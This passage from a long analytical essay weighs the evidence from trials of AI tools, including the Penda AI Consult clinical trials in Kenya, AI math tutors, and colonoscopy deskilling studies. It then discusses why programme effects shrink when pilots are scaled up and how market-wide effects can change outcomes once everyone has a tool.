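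*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 of the clinics, after Penda had given the tool to half of its clinicians. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, but independent physicians rated the notes. The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

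The tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. If that was a 13% reduction, the raters must have found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool. Yet only about 4% of patients were still unwell when Penda called. Most patients with a recorded treatment error must therefore have felt better anyway, either because the error was minor or because the illness would have passed without treatment.

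This limits how much the tool could have helped patients in the short run. Suppose treatment errors caused every case in which a patient failed to improve, and the errors the tool prevented were typical. A 13% cut in errors would then lower the share of unwell patients by 13%, from 4.3% to about 3.7%. The observed 3.8% is close to that limit, but the difference between 4.3% and 3.8% is so small that it could easily be due to chance.

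Ratings of notes can also exaggerate an improvement in care, because AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more down. A clinician who asks about a cough but doesn't record it will appear to have made an error. Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits, and its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, a larger reduction than the physicians' ratings showed. GPT-4.1 may rate notes by standards similar to GPT-4o's, since OpenAI made both models.

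### What happened to patients

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, across all 16 clinics. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.

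The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group they came from.

The notes were again better. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a more favourable rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But the rate of treatment failure did not differ significantly. It was 2.2% among patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% among the rest, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

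Some of the improvement in the notes did not carry over to patient care. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly, diagnose high blood pressure or refer malnourished children, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts and ignored 23.2%. In 72% of cases, the physicians thought the officer's decision on how far to follow the advice was not justified.

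It can even be unclear whether a change in a process outcome is good. Officers with the tool classified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool may have identified some patients who already had diabetes, so officers no longer listed them as merely at risk. If so, the lower figure is an improvement, but it could also mean that officers missed people at risk.

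### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, yet an odds ratio of 0.77 means the odds of failure were 23% lower. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two groups of officers saw patients at different clinics. At Kawangware, officers with the tool saw 329 of the 353 patients in the analysis. At Pipeline, they saw only 90 of 675. With about six officers per clinic, a lottery can easily produce such imbalances.

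If some clinics have sicker patients, these imbalances distort the raw comparison. In this invented example, the tool lowers the failure rate by a fifth at both clinics:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 84 of 3,500 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 90 of 5,000 (1.8%) | 96 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

The combined failure rate is higher with the tool only because most of the patients seen with it came from clinic B, where failures are more common. Agweyu and colleagues made the better comparison by using a model that allows for differences between clinics and between officers.

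Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, as Meager's did for microcredit. Kawangware had only 24 patients without the tool. At a failure rate of 2%, about 0.5 failures would be expected among them, so that clinic's own data provide almost no evidence of the tool's effect there.

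### Neither proof of no benefit nor proof of safety

The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 includes both a large benefit and a slight harm. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A drop that large seems never to have been likely, since the tool had cut errors by only about 15% in the earlier study.

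If the true odds ratio is 0.77, a trial of this size would find a significant effect only about a third of the time. It would need more than three times as many patients to have an 80% chance of finding one. A ministry should therefore not conclude that AI Consult does nothing for patients, but it also has no firm evidence of a benefit.

The trial is even weaker evidence about serious harm. Only 14 patients in the analysis with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. The odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with the tool nearly doubling the odds. Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe in their abstract, and independent reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospitalizations to it, but the researchers also warn against reading the result as "evidence of safety equivalence". They had not set a limit in advance on acceptable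 extra harm, whereas the MASAI researchers had set one for interval cancers.

If an event does not occur among *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The analysis included 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool, so even if the reviewers were right about every case, AI Consult could cause one serious harm in about every 1,560 visits, or more than 200 a year across Penda's clinics. Nothing suggests that it does, but the trial could not rule this out.

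Rare events need large trials because the difference to be detected shrinks with the event rate. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of patients needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the event rates without and with the tool. If failures fall from 2% to 1%, *n* is about 2,300. If deaths and hospitalizations fall from 4 per 1,000 to 3 per 1,000, *n* is about 55,000, or 110,000 patients in total. The number rises further because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues likewise concluded that detecting modest effects on rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave a figure of about 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second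 pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR that the station republished.

Two weeks may also be too short. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared up and he might not have counted as a treatment failure. The main outcome could miss this kind of benefit, though one case does not show how often the tool prevents such mistakes.

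### How far the Kenyan result applies

Agweyu and colleagues give several reasons why the effect could differ elsewhere. All 16 clinics belong to one private, urban network, while rural and public clinics have different patients, staff and equipment. Penda also audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which leaves less for AI to improve. Korom and colleagues report that an earlier set of computerized reminders and other quality work had raised Penda's adherence to guidelines from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%. The trial team therefore thinks AI Consult might help more in clinics with fewer resources.

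That is plausible for the notes, but less certain for patients. AI Consult needs electronic records, and a correct treatment plan does little good if the clinic has run out of the drug. In richer countries, the difficulty is that standards of care are already high. Richard Riley, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the findings still need evaluation in such settings. His colleague Alastair Denniston adds that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. The same improvement in decisions could have a larger effect on a hospital ward, where more patients are at risk.

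The researchers also describe their result as a benchmark for one point in time, because newer models will probably reason better. But officers fully followed so few of the red alerts that better advice alone might not help much.

### Scores with the AI and without it

With AI tutors, the more immediate measure is often how well students do while using the tool. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading this measure can be. In the experiment, mentioned earlier, nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4, with a version designed to protect learning, or without AI. The AI sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum.

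*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that during practice, students with plain GPT-4 did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the protective version did 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used plain GPT-4 did 17% worse than those who had never had it, and the advantage of the protective version was gone. Bastani and colleagues think students had used plain GPT-4 as a "crutch". A school that judged by practice scores would rank plain GPT-4 above ordinary practice, although it was the worst of the three for learning.

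Later trials suggest that a gain made with AI can shrink without reversing. In the NUMI experiment in Tennessee, the tutor clearly helped students recover from mistakes during practice, but their advantage a week later was small and could have been due to chance. In the Port Loko trial, students took the final test on paper, without Gemini, so their scores did not depend on having AI help during the test.

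Whether a study should measure performance with or without the tool depends on whether people will have it when they need to perform. A clinical officer at Penda can use AI Consult at every visit, so it makes sense to judge her decisions with the tool switched on. A student usually has to take exams without AI, and needs to understand fractions well enough to notice when an AI has misread the question. Employers of programmers or accountants may care about both measures, since some tasks allow AI and others require checking its work.

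### Eight weeks and "1.2 to 1.7 years"

Even a test taken without AI measures lasting knowledge only indirectly. Google presents the gain of 0.258 SD from an eight-week trial in Port Loko as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The range matches a conversion that *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019) proposed to help ministers understand standard deviations.

Evans and Yuan used reading tests that the World Bank had given to adults aged 15 to 64 in cities in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam. They compared people with different amounts of schooling, up to 12 years. One method takes the average difference in score between people with adjacent years of schooling, and another uses a regression that also accounts for age and sex. An extra year of school went with a reading score 0.15 to 0.21 SD higher. Dividing the Port Loko gain by these figures gives

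0.258 / 0.21 ≈ 1.2 years, and 0.258 / 0.15 ≈ 1.7 years

The conversion treats one standard deviation (SD) in mathematics among Port Loko students as equal to one in reading among adults in five other countries. The adults include people who left school after two years and people who finished twelve, so their skills vary far more than those of students in two neighbouring grades. If one SD among the students represents half as much skill as one SD among the adults, the gain is worth only 0.6 to 0.9 years.

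The comparison of adults could also err in the other direction. People who stay in school longer may have been better readers to begin with, so part of the 0.15 to 0.21 SD may not come from schooling. If a year of school adds less than that, each standard deviation corresponds to more years of schooling. These data cannot show which error is larger.

The number of years also depends on which schools set the yearly rate of learning. Evans and Yuan estimate that students in Finland gain about 0.3 SD in reading per year, and at that rate the Port Loko gain would be worth less than a year. A tool can therefore appear to add more years simply because students learn less in a year of ordinary school. The range of 1.2 to 1.7 years also leaves out the trial's sampling error. The same conversion gives about 0.1 to 3.3 years when applied to the ends of the 95% interval, 0.027 and 0.488 SD.

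Converting a test-score gain into learning time is meaningless when ordinary progress on the test is close to zero. *Teaching with Gemini* reports that the control students' scores rose by only 0.007 SD over the same term, with a standard error of about 0.09. Dividing the gain of 0.258 SD by 0.007 gives 37 terms of learning, which is absurd.

The test probably made the figure larger. Half of its questions covered topics taught during the trial, whereas the adults took a general reading test. Many of the adults had also left school years earlier and had had time to forget what they learned there. The Port Loko students took their test at the end of the trial, and nobody has yet reported how much they remembered later.

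Evans and Yuan also convert test scores into future earnings, which requires gains to last, and they call this "a strong assumption". In a review they cite, researchers measured outcomes an average of 13 months after treatment. When researchers have followed gains for longer, some have lasted, while others have shrunk or vanished. In Kenya, adults who scored 1 SD higher on the reading test earned about 59% more. Applying that figure to Port Loko would imply that eight weeks with Gemini raise wages by 15% for life, which few people would believe.

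A comparison with other programmes needs fewer assumptions. *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (Evans and Yuan, 2020) collected results from 96 randomized trials in low- and middle-income countries. The median effect on mathematics was 0.07 SD, and a tenth of effects were above 0.31 SD. The estimate for Guided Learning would fall in the top fifth, which is impressive for an eight-week programme. The comparison is still rough, because effects on multiple-choice tests, like the one in Port Loko, were about twice as large as those on tests with open questions. But telling a minister that the gain was larger than in most trials would be less misleading than saying that students gained a year and a half.

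### Doctors' skills after months with AI

Tools can also change what people are able to do without them. Among Penda clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the first study. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, since clinicians avoided the problem before the AI mentioned it. But some of what the clinicians learned may have been which boxes to fill in.

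Doctors at four Polish endoscopy centers appeared to get worse at finding adenomas without AI after the centers began using it for some colonoscopies. Budzyń et al. (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after it was introduced. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

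Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that most of the doctors' detection rates declined, although each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that this "points to a genuine change in behavior". Doctors who are used to a system that marks polyps may search less actively when it is off. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, and the patients, season or workload may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue or reverse.

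A Norwegian study published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards.

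The last figure probably does not show a lasting improvement. Three doctors with high detection rates from the start performed 338 of the 476 final examinations in the less experienced group. After Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds ratio comparing the final phase with the first was 1.03, almost no change. The less experienced doctors may also have improved with practice during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

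The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. In Poland, the adjusted odds ratio for finding an adenoma after exposure was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). For experienced doctors in Norway, it was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). Both intervals include a 15–20% fall in the odds. The studies also measured different outcomes. The Norwegian count excludes polyps under 5 mm, which doctors may be most likely to miss when they stop searching closely.

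The size of any loss in unaided skill matters most to hospitals where doctors often work without AI. Suppose AI adds 14 percentage points to the detection rate when it is on, as in the trial by Repici and colleagues, and exposure to it lowers the unaided rate by 6 points, as in Poland. A hospital that used AI in half of its colonoscopies would gain an average of 4 points, not the 7 it would expect if unaided skill stayed the same. If it used AI in fewer than 30%, its doctors would find fewer adenomas overall than before they had it.

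## Why effects shrink when a pilot is expanded

The sixth premise is that a programme can be delivered as well at many sites as at a few. A research team can find twelve good field monitors for twelve schools, but a ministry with thousands of schools may not be able to find or pay enough people of the same quality. Researchers use the term "voltage drop" for the loss of effect when a programme expands from a pilot.

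The term comes from implementation science, the study of how well proven practices work in ordinary use. In *The Science of Using Science*, Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019) write that researchers in that field mostly attribute shrinking effects to poor fidelity, meaning that staff stop delivering the programme as its designers intended. The paper also considers costs, because a programme can keep its full effect and still stop being worthwhile if each additional pupil costs more to serve.

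The University of Chicago economist John List brought the idea that effects shrink when a pilot is expanded to a wide audience with his 2022 book *The Voltage Effect*. In a lecture printed in *The Annual Proceedings of The Wealth and Well-Being of Nations* (List, Samek and colleagues, 2023), he says his interest began with a preschool he founded in Chicago Heights, a poor community south of Chicago. The children's test scores rose quickly, but policymakers told him not to expect the same from a larger programme. They said experts had often promised them great results, and the expanded programmes had never come close.

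List gives five reasons why an effect may shrink when a pilot is expanded. The pilot's result may have been a false positive. Its participants may have gained more than other people would. It may have relied on something hard to find more of, such as exceptional staff. Widespread use may have side effects that a pilot is too small to produce, and the cost per person may rise. Luck and unusual participants can make a pilot's result too high even if delivery never changes, so a smaller effect after expansion does not by itself show that delivery got worse.

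In *John List's The Voltage Effect*, Collins (2023) finds all five causes sensible but objects that List, who made his name by insisting on experiments, draws them from his own experience. One of List's examples is the restaurant chain Jamie's Italian, which could copy its simple recipes but not its founder, the chef Jamie Oliver. This explanation for the chain's collapse is plausible, but a single case can't show which cause was responsible.

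### Staff, supervision and cost

After the Tennessee experiment with smaller classes, California cut class sizes statewide and had to hire far more teachers. According to Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, more of the teachers had neither experience nor full certification, which reduced the benefit of smaller classes, and the gains were much smaller than in Tennessee. California might have kept its standards by offering higher pay, but that would have raised costs. A shortage of skilled staff can therefore reduce a programme's effect or raise its cost, depending on how officials respond.

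The loss also depends on how well employers can recognize good staff. Suppose that tutors who apply for a job would raise scores by 0.20 SD on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between tutors. A pilot that could identify and hire the best tenth would get an average effect of 0.38 SD, while an expanded programme that had to hire half of all applicants would get 0.28 SD. But if employers choose tutors by interview ratings that have a correlation of only 0.2 with later performance, the effects would be about 0.24 SD in the pilot and 0.22 SD in the expanded programme, a loss of only about 0.02 SD. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, also note that tutor quality may not fall if screening predicts it poorly.

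Supervision can also weaken. Center for Global Development's *Scaling Programs Effectively* describes a programme of home visits to stimulate young children's learning. In Jamaica, it reached fewer than 70 children and had large benefits later in their lives. The effects were more than two-thirds smaller among 700 children in Colombia, and smaller still among 70,000 in Peru. The most likely reason seems to be that training and supervision weakened as the programme grew.

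The Jamaican results may also cover only families who received visits, while the later ones include families who turned them down. But refusals alone could explain a fall of more than two-thirds only if fewer than a third of families accepted. The Jamaican researchers may also have used more sensitive tests of child development.

Expansion can make delivery cheaper. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that an American programme to improve behaviour in schools cost less per school once states had built up their own trainers and coaches. Costs fell because people who had learned the job could teach others.

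### Evidence from 265 tutoring trials

Kraft and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on programme size. They collected 265 randomized trials in which human tutors taught students one at a time or in groups of up to eight. The trials took place in wealthy countries, mostly with young children learning to read, and 59% tested programmes for fewer than 100 students. The average effect was 0.42 SD overall but much smaller in larger programmes.

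| Students assigned to tutoring | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD |
| 100–399 | 0.32 SD |
| 400–999 | 0.25 SD |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD |

American officials mostly want to know how a large programme will affect scores on standard tests. In American trials that used such tests, Kraft and colleagues found that tutoring had an average effect of 0.21 SD in programmes with 400–999 students and 0.16 SD in larger ones. These effects are between a third and a half of the overall average, though still large for a big education programme. The estimate for the largest programmes is very imprecise because only nine trials in the whole collection tutored 1,000 or more students. Yet about three-quarters of American public school students live in districts where a typical tutoring programme would be that large.

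The table compares different programmes, so it does not show what happened to any one of them as it grew. Small programmes served a larger share of students who were learning English, had disabilities or came from poor families, who may gain more from tutoring. Small groups of similar students also have a narrower spread of scores, which inflates effects measured in standard deviations. Selective publication may also contribute. Kraft and colleagues found no suspicious pattern in the distribution of results, but the average effect was 0.45 SD in peer-reviewed articles and 0.22 SD in other reports.

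Some of the decline appears to come from how programmes were designed. Planned tutoring averaged 27 hours in programmes with 1,000 or more students and 39 hours in those with 100–399. Larger programmes were also less likely to offer one-to-one teaching. The link between size and effect shrank by about 30% after adjusting for these and many other recorded differences, including the type of test. Few of the trials measured how well tutors and schools carried out their plans, so it is unclear from the review how much of the remaining 70% was due to worse delivery.

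Studies of large programmes without random assignment found even smaller effects. In eight American districts that together tutored more than 12,000 students, the estimated gains were 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, neither statistically significant. Many students had fewer sessions than planned. In Nashville, by contrast, the district hired its own teachers as tutors and students attended often, but reading scores rose by only 0.09 SD and mathematics scores did not rise. Good attendance and qualified tutors were evidently not enough to reproduce the effects of the small trials.

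Kraft had called for more tutoring after the pandemic. He told The Hechinger Report that he had not paid enough attention to whether the earlier programmes resembled tutoring on this scale, and that researchers needed to "recalibrate" their expectations.

One group of tutoring programmes had effects that did not decline with size, at least up to 1,000 students. These programmes met in person at school during the day, at least three times a week, for at least 15 hours in total. Each tutor had no more than three students and followed a set curriculum. This finding comes from recent American trials with standard tests, and it leaves out extreme results. Only one larger programme had all of these features, so nobody knows whether the effect would hold in a district that tutors 10,000 students. The features are also expensive, and a district under pressure to reach more students will be tempted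 to assign six to each tutor.

### The same programme under a charity and a government

When a pilot expands, a government often takes over from the charity or research team that ran it. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested this change directly. The programme gave schools an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract, at lower pay than a civil servant. Schools could use the teacher to reduce class sizes, and the teacher had a reason to work hard because renewal was supposed to depend on performance. Earlier trials in several countries had found that such teachers raised learning at low cost.

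Bold and colleagues randomly assigned 192 state primary schools from all eight Kenyan provinces to three groups of 64. One group got an extra contract teacher managed by the charity World Vision Kenya, another got one managed by the government under the same contracts, and the third got no extra teacher. After about 16 months, an extra teacher had raised test scores by roughly 0.18 standard deviations under World Vision and by almost nothing under the government. Each organization had 64 schools, so the number of schools can't explain the gap, and measured differences between the teachers explained little of it.

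The government did the routine work of the program less well than World Vision. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning in Kenya* reports that 85% of the government's schools had a monitoring visit, compared with 96% of World Vision's. When pay was late, the government's teachers waited three months for it, while World Vision's waited two. The government's teachers were in class 63% of the time, compared with 73% for World Vision's. Bold and colleagues found that schools with longer pay delays had smaller gains in test scores, but found no clear link between gains and monitoring visits.

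Politics probably mattered too. Four months into the experiment, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. The experiment's government-hired teachers were more likely than World Vision's to identify with the union and less likely to believe that their jobs depended on performance, so the same written contract gave them a weaker incentive. An ordinary pilot, run by a charity in a few dozen schools, is unlikely to provoke a national union, so it could not have revealed this problem.

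Despite this result, governments may still be able to run such programmes. Where the government combined higher pay and central hiring with training for the parents and staff who oversee each school, scores rose by 0.53 SD. Only four schools had that combination, and it was the best of the eight that the government tried, so the true gain is probably smaller. The national programme did not adopt the features that had worked best. Bold and colleagues also cite mass deworming, which charities tested and governments then successfully took over.

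### Where "50 to 90 percent" comes from

List (2026), in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs*, writes that by one estimate 50 to 90 percent of results "will lose voltage at scale", in fields from software to medicine and education. His only citation is his own 2022 book. The range and the fields closely match a set of figures on Straight Talk on Evidence, a website written by staff of the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, and the estimate may well come from there. Straight Talk on Evidence reports that:

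- 80–90% of 13,000 randomized tests at Google and Microsoft reportedly found no significant effect;
- later, more definitive trials overturned 50–80% of positive results from early medical studies;
- close to 90% of 90 education programmes in trials for the US government had weak or no positive effects;
- about 75% of job programmes tested for the US Department of Labor had weak or no positive effects.

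Most of these figures show how often ideas failed a rigorous test, and many of those ideas may never have worked anywhere. The medical figure is based on later trials of positive findings, but it mainly shows how often early studies are wrong. None of the figures measures how much an effect shrinks when a pilot is expanded.

The lower end of List's range would also be unremarkable, because if researchers measured the same unchanging effect twice without bias, the second estimate would be lower about half the time by chance. A ministry needs to know how much effects shrink, and the tutoring review is more useful for that, even though it can't separate expansion from other differences between programmes.

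### Why officials can't simply discount pilot results

Effects can shrink when a pilot is expanded even if officials know that pilots tend to overstate them. *A Simple Rational Expectations Model of the Voltage Effect*, by Al-Ubaydli, Lai and List, shows why. In the model, nobody makes systematic mistakes about other people's motives, but researchers know things about their pilots that the government does not.

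himaginary (2023), in *ボルテージ効果の簡単な合理的期待モデル*, a post on a Japanese economics blog, explains the incentives. Researchers may prefer participants who respond strongly, because such people are cheaper to recruit and less likely to drop out. A large effect is also easier to publish and more likely to persuade a government to expand the programme, which can bring the researcher prestige and consulting fees. Researchers who care enough about their long-run reputation will resist, since a failed expansion would damage it. More short-sighted ones will use their private knowledge to choose favourable participants.

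An invented example shows how effects can shrink even when the buyer's forecast is right on average. Suppose one tutor raises scores by 0.30 SD in every school, while another does so only in enthusiastic schools and averages 0.10 SD across the country. The second is piloted in enthusiastic schools, so both developers report 0.30 SD. The ministry cannot tell the two tutors apart, but it knows that half of such reports come from tutors of the second kind, so it expects 0.20 SD. If a gain of 0.15 SD would justify the price, expanding either tutor is reasonable, but half of the expanded programmes will deliver only a third of the reported effect. If the ministry needs 0.25 SD, it will reject both tutors, including the one that works everywhere.

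The model concerns who takes part in a pilot, but the same reasoning applies to how the pilot is delivered. A developer knows how often its technicians stepped in to keep a lesson going, but a ministry that reads only the average effect does not. The model is theoretical and does not estimate how much of the drop in effects in real programmes comes from hidden information.

### Does software escape the drop?

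Software is much easier to copy than the work of tutors, teachers and home visitors. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recommend using technology wherever possible, other things being equal, to keep a programme close to its original design. This approach seems to work for more of a programme with AI than with earlier software, because a model can also do some of the explaining and advising that once required a person. The thousandth school can have the same AI tutor as the first, at little extra cost.

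An AI tool's effect would not shrink when a pilot is expanded if every site got the same model, the model produced most of the effect, each site could supply everything else the tool needs, and the total cost per user stayed low.

Every site can usually get the same model, and the model can stay accurate through a large expansion. Google's eye-screening system was still very accurate after screening about 600,000 people in India, and AI-supported breast screening found more cancers in Germany's large programme too. Developers can also see from usage records which schools have stopped using an AI tutor, which makes supervision cheaper. But a faulty update can reach every school on the same day and affect many more students than a poor human tutor would, although the developer can also correct it everywhere at once. Heavy demand can also slow the software down, as it did when thousands of students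 used the NUMI tutor in Tennessee.

The model may not produce most of the effect. Students in the Khanmigo trial seldom wrote to the AI, and supervised practice may account for most of their gain. A district that copied the software but left out the supervised sessions could lose most of the benefit. In Kenya, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of AI Consult's red alerts. Installing the same model in more clinics will not make clinicians elsewhere follow its advice more often.

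### What each new site has to supply

The table separates the parts of three kinds of tool by how they expand.

| | AI tutor | Clinic aid | Farm advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies almost freely | Model and tutoring instructions | Model and alert settings | Forecasts and recorded messages |
| Needs local adaptation | Lesson prompts and curriculum | Treatment guidelines and records software | Language, crops, soil and weather |
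| Each site has to supply | Charged devices, a connection and trained teachers | Clinicians who act on alerts, drugs and follow-up | Seed and lime in nearby shops, and people to answer hard questions |

Adapting an AI tool does not necessarily take more work as more people use it. Once someone has matched an AI tutor to Sierra Leone's curriculum, every school in the country can use that version, but another country needs its own. AI can reduce this work by drafting translations and lesson prompts, though local teachers still have to check them.

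The needs in the last row grow with every new site, and a failure in any of them can stop a lesson. Suppose a Gemini lesson requires charged devices, a working connection, a trained teacher and a period that the school has not cancelled. If each condition holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 81% of lessons go ahead. If each holds only 80% of the time after expansion, about 41% do. Students then get about half as many lessons with the same software. If learning is proportional to the number of lessons, the effect in Port Loko would fall from 0.26 to about 0.13 SD.

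In Port Loko, the field monitors kept many of these conditions in place, with about one monitor for every 73 students assigned to Gemini. At that ratio, a programme for a million students would need almost 14,000 monitors, or about 7,000 if each monitor looked after twice as many students. The Kenyan government hired more contract teachers than that within a few months, so recruiting on this scale is possible. But the AI tutor would depend on a large public workforce, and late pay or weak supervision could reduce its effect, as they may have done in Kenya.

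Effects should shrink less in schools and clinics that already have the necessary staff and equipment. Breast screening centres in Germany already had radiologists, digital images and a system for calling women back, so they mainly had to add software. A village school without reliable electricity would have to build most of the system needed to support an AI tutor.

### What the low prices leave out

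The state government of Odisha now runs a phone advice service for farmers. As the number of users grew, the yearly cost per farmer fell from about 70 cents to 20 cents or less. Farmers already had phones, and most of the service consisted of recorded messages that cost little to send to one more person. An AI version could have similar costs.

The AI trials also report low prices, but these cover only part of what is needed to run the tools. The $15 per student per year for the Khanmigo programme in Tennessee leaves out the pay of the adults who ran the remedial sessions. A district without such sessions would have to pay for them. If an adult costs $30 an hour and supervises six students for half an hour on each of 180 school days, the 90 hours would cost $2,700, or $450 per student. The total would then be $465 per student, of which the software would account for at most $15.

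The benefit would also be different in a district that had no remedial sessions. The gain of about 0.06 SD in Tennessee came from replacing one kind of staffed remedial session with another. A district without sessions would be adding both teaching time and software, and the trial did not measure that combined effect. Dividing $15 by 0.06 SD therefore gives a misleading estimate of cost-effectiveness there.

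In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the model cost about $0.04 per patient, or $40 a day for all 16 clinics at 1,000 patients a day. The trial's best estimate, which is uncertain, was that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. At that rate, the model would cost $8 per failure prevented.

The $0.04 excludes the cost of the surrounding system. A clinic that keeps paper records would need computers, software, a reliable connection and someone to maintain them. Clinicians' time also costs money. If reading the advice adds one minute to a visit, and an officer's time costs $3 an hour, the extra minute costs $0.05, more than the model itself. If the advice leads to more tests or referrals, the clinic or patient also has to pay for those.

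## What changes when everyone has the tool

The seventh premise is that the effect on one person does not depend on how many others have the tool. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, note that researchers who make this assumption take drug trials as their model. One patient's pill does not affect another patient's blood pressure, so a drug that works in a few hundred people should work equally well in a million. But farmers sell in the same markets, students compete for the same university places, and patients wait for the same specialists, so how much one person gains from a tool can depend on how many others have it.

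Let Y(*d*, *s*) be a person's average outcome, where *d* is 1 for someone who has the tool and 0 for someone who doesn't, and *s* is the share of people who have it. A small pilot estimates Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), because almost nobody else has the tool. A ministry that plans to give it to everyone needs to know Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). The two differences are equal if *s* doesn't affect the outcome.

### Local spillovers and market-wide effects

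A spillover is an effect on people who did not get the tool. Some spillovers are local and can appear in even the smallest pilot. For example, a farmer may repeat advice to a neighbour. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinical officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics. If reading the advice slowed down visits, patients of both groups would have waited longer, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the delay. The comparison would also have missed a benefit if officers shared what they had learned from the tool with colleagues who didn't have it.

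Assigning the tool to whole schools, clinics or villages reduces these spillovers, but it does much less to limit general-equilibrium effects, which are changes in prices, wages, queues or competition that appear only when many people have the tool. For example, if treated and untreated villages sell grain in the same market town, a change in grain prices there affects both groups, even if they have no other contact.

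### A bigger harvest at a lower price

Suppose that farming advice raises harvests by 5% at no extra cost, and that farmers sell everything they grow. If only a few farmers get the advice, the price of grain stays the same and their revenue rises by 5%.

If every farmer in a closed market follows the advice, there is 5% more grain to sell, and the price has to fall until people buy it. How far it falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the elasticity is −0.5, so that a 1% price cut raises purchases by only half a percent. The price then has to fall by about 10%, and farmers' revenue becomes

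1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945

of what it was, a loss of 5.5%. Each farmer still has a reason to follow the advice, because one who ignored it would sell the old harvest at the new price and lose 10%.

Buyers get 5% more grain for 5.5% less money. If farmers originally earned $100 million, they lose $5.5 million, while the lower price is worth about $10 million to buyers. The country as a whole gains nearly $5 million, but a programme meant to raise farmers' incomes has lowered them.

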